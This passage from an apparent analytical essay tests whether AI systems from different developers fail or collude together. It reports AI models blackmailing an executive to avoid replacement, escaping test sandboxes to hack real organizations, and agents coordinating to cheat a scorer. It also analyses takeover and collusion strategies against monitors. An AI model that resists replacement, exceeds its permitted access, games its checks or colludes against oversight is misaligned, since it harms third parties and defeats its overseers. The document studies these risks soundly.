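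Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But it helped mainly by overruling one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 tests and accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures. The groups that did fail did so on about 416 tests on average, and none on more than 419, because voting removed the errors that only one member made but had almost no effect on the error that members shared.

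In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write code in five languages for 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from a single model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Using different models helped considerably, but changing the prompt made little difference.

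Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept. Nogueira and colleagues' score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. This exaggerates the change, because the score also increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. As a share of the highest possible score for each set of tests, it rose from roughly 68% to 77%.

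Among their 12 models, the stronger ones had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, which conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. This may be because the studies measure different things. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and good models may all choose the same one, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. All three studies also used models much weaker than today's best, so it is unclear whether the most capable systems now fail in more similar or less similar ways.

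### What counts as independent

The amount of correlation researchers find depends heavily on what they compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used and found that much of the apparent correlation could disappear under a different comparison. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

Two models can be right and wrong on the same questions more often than their accuracy predicts, because the same questions are hard for both. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is right half the time overall, so a baseline that considers only accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, even if their answers are independent within the easy group and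 within the hard group.

Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers and included it in the baseline. This removed much of the excess correlation, which became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

Their other experiment points in the opposite direction. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation among them using the baseline that included difficulty. The method treated any question that all of these models got wrong as a hard question. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the larger group better showed which questions were hard in general.

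If all the leading models share a weakness, this method will count it as difficulty. Jo and colleagues can't determine whether the models on HELM fail independently once difficulty is accounted for, or are so similar that their dependence doesn't show in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation between models' failures.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but it was rare for every model to decide against the same person. Changing the prompt also somewhat varied a single model's predictions. These results are more encouraging than those from Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, although the tasks were different.

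The simple baseline is the right one for estimating risk, because a situation that is hard for every system can still make them all fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with a model from the 1980s. The chance that two systems both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across situations. The covariance is positive if situations hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

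For example, suppose one situation in a hundred is so difficult that each system has a 50% chance of failing, and in all other situations the chance is about 0.5%. Each system then fails 1% of the time. Two systems fail together about 0.25% of the time, which is 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With 20 systems, at least ten fail together about 0.6% of the time. This happens even though the systems don't influence each other and share no defect beyond finding the same situations hard.

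The baseline that includes difficulty is more useful for deciding what to do. If a situation is hard for any system, buying another developer's model will not help much, and it would be better to keep AI systems out of it. If the failures come from something the developers could change, another developer's model might help.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe a case where adding models helps only if there is also more training data. If the models share a training sample that contains nobody from some rare group, they may all misjudge the same people. If each model has a separate sample, the chance that all of them are wrong about a given person falls quickly as models are added. For example, if each model has a 20% chance of error, five models would all be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

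Tieman and Markou's study uses a correction for chance that falls between the two baselines. For each question, it accounts for how often the other 36 models give the same wrong answer. The pairs still shared more errors than this correction predicted, so tempting wrong answers probably do not fully explain the overlap.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

These studies all cover incorrect answers, poor forecasts or faulty programs, whereas Premise 3 is about systems that act against people who can no longer stop them. Correlated test errors are therefore evidence against the premise only if a few other assumptions hold.

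Using shared test errors to predict whether AI systems will fail dangerously together assumes that models which make the same mistakes also tend to have the same harmful dispositions. A model usually gets a chemistry question wrong because it lacks knowledge or skill. A harmful action may require a lot of both, as well as a tendency to use them against people. Two models could miss the same chemistry questions but differ in whether they would deceive their developers, or they could have different gaps in their knowledge but deceive people in the same circumstances. Test errors could therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the correlation between dangerous failures. Direct tests of harmful behavior are better evidence of that correlation.

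The systems would also have to encounter the same trigger at about the same time. A benchmark gives every model the same question, but systems in use face different situations. Four of Knight and Leveson's programs contained the same mistake about comparing angles. It caused each program to fail between 71 and 206 tests, but caused more than one to fail the same test only eight times. If a shared flaw rarely makes systems fail together, people may have time to find it in one system before others fail, unless something triggers it in many systems at once, such as a malicious instruction that spreads quickly online.

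Finally, the correlation would have to hold for very rare failures. Many models in these studies get a large share of the questions wrong, whereas a dangerous system might behave well a million times before it does something catastrophic. Nogueira and colleagues' edge cases suggest that failures become more alike in unusual situations, but those situations are still far more common than the ones in which such a system would fail.

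Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently. Suppose two systems each fail once in a million uses. If they are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion uses. A common cause that strikes once in a hundred million uses would make joint failures 10,000 times more frequent, but researchers would need about a hundred million trials to see it once. For failures this rare, the case for premise 3 has to rest on knowing what the systems have in common.

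## Shared training methods and suppliers as causes of joint failure

Competing developers train on much of the same text, copy one another's methods and hire the same outside firms, so their AI systems could fail together for many reasons. It is less clear that these shared causes make the systems behave alike when something goes wrong.

### How separate developers come to share faults

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers take much of that text from the same sources. OpenAI reported in 2020 that 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta reported 67% for its first LLaMA model in 2023. If the web contains many stories in which a threatened machine lies to survive, any model trained on it could learn that pattern.

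Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which people, other models or automatic tests score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A flaw in the scoring can produce the same bad behavior in separate models. For example, if a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests. This could happen at every company that uses such rewards, even if the companies share no data.

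Companies copy published methods. In 2022, OpenAI described how it trained its InstructGPT models with human feedback, and other chatbot developers soon used similar techniques. Copying makes systems more alike but not necessarily worse, because it can spread safety improvements as well as faults.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct route to joint failure. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own models. Each smaller model started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, so it combines one company's base model with reasoning patterns from another's.

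Developers buy data, computing power and safety tests from vendors. A vendor's mistake can affect several developers even if their models have nothing in common.

These causes differ in how close together in time they make systems fail. Developers may train on the same flawed web text months apart, and the flaw may have no effect on a model until something triggers it. A vendor's fault can expose every customer's systems on the same day. But it may also be easier to repair, because the vendor can fix it once for everybody, whereas each developer might have to retrain its own model to remove a flaw learned from web text.

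### Whether fine-tuning can change a system's alignment

Hubinger predicted in 2020 that advanced systems would be either all aligned or all misaligned. This prediction depends on how much fine-tuning can change the systems. Shah objected that developers would fine-tune systems very differently for different tasks, which could make their alignment differ.

Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do everything its developer needs. After that, it mostly specifies which task to do, as a clever prompt might. He didn't expect this to change whether the system is aligned. In his view, the system is either trying to do the tasks people give it or has some other objective, which it keeps when it moves to a new task.

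Suppose a hospital and a bank fine-tune the same base model. If Shah is right, one resulting system could be well aligned and the other badly aligned, because the two organizations rewarded different behavior. But if Hubinger is right, a hidden objective in the base model would probably survive fine-tuning in both systems.

Shah asked whether Hubinger's argument already applied to GPT-3 and, if not, what would change in later systems. He guessed that later systems would become "mesa-optimizers", meaning trained models that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. Hubinger said this was about right, though he was fairly uncertain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether training produces systems with coherent objectives. If a model is closer to a loose collection of habits, fine-tuning could change some of them and leave the others as they were.

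Shah also saw no reason why misaligned systems should all have the same wrong goal. This has limited bearing on premise 3, because ten systems with ten different bad goals can still all fail dangerously. His stronger point was that systems from different years should differ in alignment if people can learn from the faults of one system and correct the next. Hubinger, however, expected many organizations to copy an existing method even after someone had demonstrated its safety problems.

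A 2025 experiment gives some support to both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no harmful answers to these questions.

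A small amount of fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's alignment, as Shah would expect. But the change spread far beyond coding, which fits better with Hubinger's picture of a general disposition than with separate habits for separate tasks. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose could therefore also make it worse in ways the customer never tests.

### Whether larger models vary less

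A later argument for Hubinger's side comes from the statistics of large neural networks. Suppose researchers train the same kind of network many times, with a different sample of data and different random starting weights each time. They can split its expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far these networks' average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much the individual networks differ from that average, and noise is the part no network could predict. Lower variance therefore means that separately trained networks make more similar predictions.

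Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the variance of neural networks rises, peaks and then falls as the networks grow. Statisticians had expected it to keep rising, because a larger model can fit more of the chance patterns in its training sample. Adlam and Pennington, also in 2020, found that the variance that remained in large networks was very small, around 0.001. If this holds for language models, increasing their size should make the models from separate training runs more alike.

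However, models with low average variance can still differ on rare questions. Suppose two models answer every question with 0 or 1 and disagree on one question in a thousand. Their mean squared difference is 0.001. For two independently trained networks, this difference is expected to be twice the variance, so the variance here would be only 0.0005. The models would look almost identical by this measure, even if the one question they disagree on is whether to let people shut them down.

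These studies also keep most of the training process fixed, so they are better evidence about two training runs at one company than about two companies that use different data and rewards. The pattern may not be universal either, since Lin and Dobriban found in 2021 that variance can keep rising if there are too few training examples relative to the number of input variables.

A related argument is that neural networks favor simple functions even before training begins. If so, the choice of training algorithm might make little difference, because most runs would reach similar simple solutions. This would not make models alike if their developers rewarded different behavior, since the simplest way to earn one reward may not earn another.

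### Sixteen models in the same dilemma

Developers can test for shared dispositions more directly by putting many models in the same situation and counting how often each does something harmful. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies this way.

In the main experiment, each model managed email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Other messages revealed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information, but it could threaten to expose the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model.

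| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted scenario) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted scenario) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted scenario) |

The first six models are strong evidence against premise 3, at least in this situation. Suppose Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 all faced the dilemma at once. Even if chance affected each model separately, all five would resort to blackmail about 47% of the time, so buying models from five companies would give little protection.

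However, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had rates of 80% and 1%, even though OpenAI developed both. The rates aren't fully comparable, because Lynch and colleagues changed the scenario for o3 and o4-mini after both had often misunderstood the original. Still, a gap this large suggests that two models from one company can differ more than two models from rival companies.

The scenario was also artificial. It left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behavior in real use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The results show that models from different companies can share a harmful tendency, but they are a poor estimate of how often that tendency would cause harm outside the laboratory. All nine models in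 the table are also more than a year old.

### A hidden trait that passed only between related models

Distillation could spread harmful tendencies of this kind from one company's models to another's. *Subliminal Learning*, another 2025 study, suggests that one form of transmission depends on the models' origins. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest.

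The lists didn't mention owls, but the student named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. A harmful trait could pass in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. Its student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists.

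The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For example, numbers from a model based on GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could influence each other. According to the researchers, both started from the same initial weights.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*. This changes the teacher's outputs by about *Ja*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to imitate these outputs, with squared error as the measure of difference, its own weights change by

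*b* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Ja*

where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is *a* · *b* = *η*|*Ja*|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. This is true even if the outputs are lists of numbers and the trait is a preference for owls.

The calculation no longer works if the student starts from different weights. The student's outputs then respond differently to changes in its weights, so imitating the teacher's numbers won't necessarily make its other behavior more like the teacher's.

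This supports the diversity argument, because differences in origin can block a fault that nobody would find by reading the training data. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen and Llama should be less likely to inherit hidden traits from R1 than models built on R1's own base. But they can still inherit anything that R1's answers openly show, including bad reasoning. The protection also doesn't apply when a developer trains a new model from the same base as the old one, or when several companies build on the same open-weight model.

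### One vendor's error and four developers' models

In 2026, a fault at a single vendor, Irregular, affected models from four leading developers. Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find hidden information on the computers of a fictional company. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but the test environment was connected to it by mistake, and some models broke into the systems of real organizations as a result.

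The developers and Irregular were slow to learn of this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything.

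Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and says that it told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. The public found out in stages:

| Developer | Public disclosure | Days after the first | Real systems entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | 0 | Three organizations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 5 | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | 6 | One outside service |
| Google | 18 September | 50 | Three companies |

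Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, also in tests built by the same vendor.

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August, two days after Meta's announcement, Irregular still declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. Google's incidents had happened in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought they didn't require public disclosure because they hadn't harmed the hacked companies.

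Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, he says that the controls meant to isolate the tests were not set up as intended, and that the repair was "very straightforward". In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports a somewhat different account from a person familiar with the matter, who said that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on how the tests should run and what safeguards they needed. Either way, a simple fault lasted for about three months at a firm that four competing developers relied on for safety testing.

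Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that most of the problem was one error at one supplier, although people had treated the disclosures as a series of separate breakouts. Anyone who counted them as four independent failures would have overestimated how often models fail separately and underestimated how easily they can fail together.

The models also made similar mistakes once they were online. In at least one exercise each, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target. Some of the models may have faced the same exercise. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, OpenAI's models were taking the same Irregular evaluation that had led to Anthropic's breaches.

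### What the models did once the target looked real

The models differed more in how they responded to signs that they were attacking real systems. The table uses the developers' own accounts.

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but continued each time. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. |
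| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | It noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | It treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, but stopped when it concluded that one was real. |
| Unnamed models (OpenAI) | One mistook a real website for part of the simulation. OpenAI describes no point at which it recognized the error. |
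| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Meta's first statement described the breach but not whether the model noticed that the target was real. |
| Unnamed Gemini model (Google) | It stopped in all three cases after realizing that it had entered real companies' systems. |

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model explaining away a warning. It had planned to publish harmful software in a public registry, and wrote that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then treated the computers' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had no information about.

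The same fault exposed both Opus 4.7 and Gemini, but one carried on and the other stopped, which supports premise 3 to some extent. Differences like this can limit the damage from a common cause. Suppose a fault exposes four systems at once, and each has a 50% chance of stopping when it discovers the error. The chance that all four carry on is about 6% if their responses are independent, but 50% if they share one disposition.

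However, three of the different responses came from models by a single developer. This is weak evidence against Hubinger's prediction that one company's systems would be alike in alignment. His prediction was about more advanced systems that might have goals of their own, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing such a goal.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, since only the latest of its three stopped. It cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different exercises and saw different evidence, so the same model might have stopped in one exercise and continued in another. According to Engadget, Google told the Wall Street Journal that the Gemini model in its incidents, which did stop, was not its latest. If newer models respond better, the pattern may hold within one company but not across companies.

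The differences in response also came too late to prevent the breaches, because even the models that stopped had already entered real systems. Anthropic's internal model had tried about 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into. The developers could end all of these tests, so none of the models was past its control threshold. If people could no longer stop a system, they would have to rely entirely on its own decision to stop.

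Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. That seems reasonable for most of the runs, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the target was real. A separate British test raises further doubts about Mythos 5.

### Seventeen unsanctioned actions and two

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began the British test on 25 July with models from two developers and reported the results in August 2026. The models had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final piece of information. In this test, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

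AISI told the models which networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. But it didn't explain what was allowed on the open internet, and it now considers this a possible cause of what followed. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving models from another developer. Martin says Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities and targeted real software developers in the test.

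The trigger was again the same for both developers' models, but the results differed greatly. The counts of 17 and 2 are not failure rates, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how many runs each model had and a single run could produce several events. The severity differed too. One of Sol's two actions was a failed attempt to make a server with attack code reachable from the internet, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that it affected any real system.

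Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used its fake identities to press a real person to approve harmful code. In a later review, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from this attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

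In the British test, an agent from one developer also affected the other developer's model. In its other unsanctioned action, Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. OpenAI describes no communication between the two agents, but Sol would not have had the token if the other agent had not exposed it.

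## Whether different AI systems would act together

Premise 4 of the diversity argument is that systems do not act together. But systems can coordinate in ways much less demanding than a secret pact between rival superintelligences, which may be unlikely.

### Three routes to joint action

Systems could agree on a plan in advance, as human conspirators do. They could also each predict what the others will do and act accordingly, without exchanging messages. Or one system could act first and others could join once they notice.

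| Route | What the systems must know | What they must want | What they must be able to do | Effect of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance agreement | That the others exist and may be willing | A result that each prefers to staying under human control | Communicate secretly, and trust or enforce promises | Different goals still allow a bargain, but different attitudes make it likelier that somebody tells people |
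| Mutual prediction | How the others reason, and that the others know this too | A result that each prefers to staying under human control | Predict the others accurately | Different ways of reasoning make prediction harder |
| Joining in | That an attempt is under way and could succeed | A share of the result, or a chance to pursue their own goals in the confusion | Notice the attempt and act in time | Different levels of caution can supply a first mover and a chain of followers |

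Suppose 20 systems could try to take control together and would share the gains equally. If having everything is worth 100 to a system, its share is worth 5. If staying under human control is worth 2 and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the system gains from joining only when the attempt has more than a 40% chance of success. A system that values its present position at more than 5 never gains. So each system has to be dissatisfied enough with its current situation to join, but the systems don't need similar goals.

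An agreement also has to stay secret, and having more systems makes that harder only if they differ in their willingness to report it. If each member independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three members, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. But if the systems are so alike that either all of them would report the plan or none would, the chance stays at 5% however many there are.

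AI systems could coordinate by predicting each other's choices, without secret messages, but only if they reason in a particular way. Suppose two systems must decide at the same moment whether to support a joint attempt to take control or betray the other to people. Each gains 3 if both support it and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each system does better by betraying whatever the other does, so conventional reasoning leads both to betray.

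Suppose the two systems reason so similarly that they make the same choice with probability *q*. A system that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3*q* from supporting the attempt and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from betraying it. Supporting is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two instances of one model might easily reach this level, but systems with different training might not. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about another's.

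The easiest way for AI systems to act together is for one to act first and others to join in. Those that join don't have to trust the first system, share its goals or predict its reasoning. Varied levels of caution can make a group easier to set off, as in Granovetter's model of riots, where the least cautious people start and each person who joins can lead someone slightly more cautious to follow.

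### Yudkowsky and Drexler on collusion

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that systems able to reason about one another's code could coordinate even if their goals had nothing in common. Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy, even for self-interested superintelligences. His argument covers only systems that people set up to answer questions and carry out plans. Several models would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would then choose a plan, and specialized systems would carry it out in small steps while other systems monitored the results.

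Drexler expects collusion to be fragile if it needs many participants and fails when even one refuses. Collusion is also harder when the systems have different histories and opposed tasks, can communicate only through a few channels, make one-off decisions, and know little about their wider situation. For example, a system that checks a program might not know which model wrote the program or how many other systems will check it. If the checker hides a dangerous flaw, another may report it, and people will then know that the first checker missed the flaw or lied.

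When Drexler published an earlier version of this argument online, Yudkowsky replied that it would be hubris to expect 20 systems far more intelligent than people not to cooperate if they could all gain from it. He argued that each system could simulate a range of possible partners and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't join this coalition because they can't predict the systems well enough. If people could predict them that well, he added, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several.

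Drexler answered that this wasn't relevant to the proposal. The claim was only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so an opponent would have to show that every arrangement fails. One participant found this standard unhelpful because people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know how likely each is to work. That objection seems right, although Drexler's point still counts against the view that collusion is inevitable.

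Yudkowsky agreed that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a traitor, but doubted that current training methods would let people find such a group. He also accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler suggested having the weaker systems design and test physical defenses, which people could build before the stronger systems arrived. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what people can achieve with systems too weak to collude reliably.

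They also disagree about what opposed roles accomplish. When a participant proposed giving some systems the objective of exposing others, Yudkowsky replied that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but that developers can't yet set goals so precisely. Anything less than exact opposition may not be enough to prevent an alliance. Suppose each of two systems values ruling the universe at 1, and values the outcome at 0 if the other system rules or if people shut both down. If the two join forces and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, which is better than being shut down. If their goals are exact opposites, each values the other's victory at −1, so the coin toss has an expected value of 0 and neither gains from the alliance.

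Another participant pointed out that the stronger partner would eventually turn on the weaker one, so such alliances would be temporary. That wouldn't help people much if the alliance lasted long enough to disempower them. The participant also made the more promising point that any systems that are even partly aligned with people would have a reason to form a coalition with people and with one another, and that their faults may be different enough to cancel out to some extent.

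Others questioned Drexler's conditions one at a time. One objection was that copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the others to decide as it does. Drexler replied that people should treat copies as a single source of information, and that they could also rerun a copy many times from the same saved state with different inputs, which would make it risky for the copy to lie. Another objection was that companies will connect many models to the internet because they are most valuable there, and that limiting their communication will then be hard. Drexler considered this a failure of only one of several safeguards.

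One participant also doubted that larger numbers make collusion harder, because dictators keep their inner circles small for fear of a coup. Which view is correct depends on how many supporters the plan needs. Suppose each member of a group independently has a 30% chance of being willing to join. If a coup needs five supporters, a group of five has enough only 0.2% of the time, but a group of 20 does 76% of the time. If the plan needs everyone, it is less likely to succeed in a larger group. Drexler's safeguards are therefore more useful for checking an answer, where one honest critic may be enough, than for preventing a takeover that needs only some of the systems.

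Drexler's position depends on most of the diversity argument. A takeover requires collusion only if no system can take control alone (premise 2). The critics must also have different faults (premise 3), and people must act on what the critics report (premise 5). The finding that AI judges favor models similar to themselves is some evidence that the critics would be less independent than Drexler hopes. Yudkowsky's position could hold even if premise 3 is true, because it doesn't require the systems to share a flaw. But it does require the systems that could prevent a takeover to prefer a deal with other AI systems over continued human control.

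### How many systems could fail at once without a plan

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a danger that depends less on clever bargaining. The scenario is a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centers, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single misbehaving system is usually not a serious problem there, because others would oppose it or tell people. But this also gives every misaligned system a reason to behave well until a takeover could succeed, and that time comes for all of them at once.

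Whether a takeover can succeed depends on how many systems take part, so obedience and rebellion can both be stable among systems with the same abilities and goals, depending on what they expect each other to do. Suppose there are 20 misaligned systems and a takeover needs 12 of them. A system that expects the others to obey people gains nothing by rebelling, since people and the other systems would stop it. But if each expects the others to rebel, all of them gain by joining.

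Christiano suggests several ways AI systems could go from obedience to rebellion. A war could make it harder for people to detect and correct problems. Some systems could start behaving strangely, which would make people appear to be losing control and lead other systems to seize whatever they want in their own small part of the world. Systems could also tell one another that it was time to rebel. Human control becomes less stable as a takeover gets easier. For example, if a war reduced the number of systems needed for a takeover from 12 to three, any three that were unwilling to wait would be enough.

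Training could make simultaneous failure more likely. If developers penalize every small failure they catch, a system might learn either to behave well or to misbehave only when people can't correct it afterwards. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. He calls the conclusions of the talk somewhat speculative and thinks the chances are in the tens of percent.

This argument depends on premise 3 being false, because Christiano's main concern is that all the most capable systems will have the same problem. Differences in disposition would help people, because systems that accept human control could oppose the others, and systems with short-term goals might fail early. Christiano gives the example of a system whose only goal is to control its own computer for 30 seconds. It has no reason to wait for a worldwide takeover, so its failure would be small and informative.

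### People are alike and still fail to coordinate

Hubinger expected very similar AI systems to cooperate easily, but similarity alone is not enough. People are also very similar to one another, and they often fail to coordinate even when everyone would benefit. For example, fishing fleets exhaust the stocks they all depend on, even though their owners have similar needs and reason in similar ways.

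However, similar people often have conflicting goals. Two people who both want to be rich each want the money for themselves, whereas two instances of a model that both want a program to pass its tests want the same outcome. Instances of one model also respond to the same information in much the same way, which makes them easier to predict than another person. So the comparison with people applies better to AI systems that each want to protect their own survival or reward than to systems that all want the same outcome in the world.

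Large numbers of people can act together, as they do in armies, companies and riots, usually because they have leaders, rules or a common signal. AI agents can invent these too, as an attack in July 2026 showed.

### Seven hundred agents and one message board

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the investigation for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the account.

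OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test of hacking skills, and meant to isolate them from one another. Faults in the test made many of the tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in software they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board.

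Most of the agents' joint projects were attempts to fool the automatic scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before 11 July, when one of them found a promising way in, and over 90% were involved soon afterwards. About 700 took part in total. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI didn't run that check. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without correcting this mistake.

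One agent did much of the organizing before the attack. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger computing budget, and the older agent gave it a file of notes. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed part of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that began with this agent.

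However, other agents took over as the main coordinators of the attack itself and assigned participants to specialized groups. The 11 most important coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had all stopped running by early 12 July, along with many other agents, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity fell sharply, so it is unclear whether the group could have replaced its coordinators.

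The agents quickly developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop one another from interfering. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove which agent had written a message. But the rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

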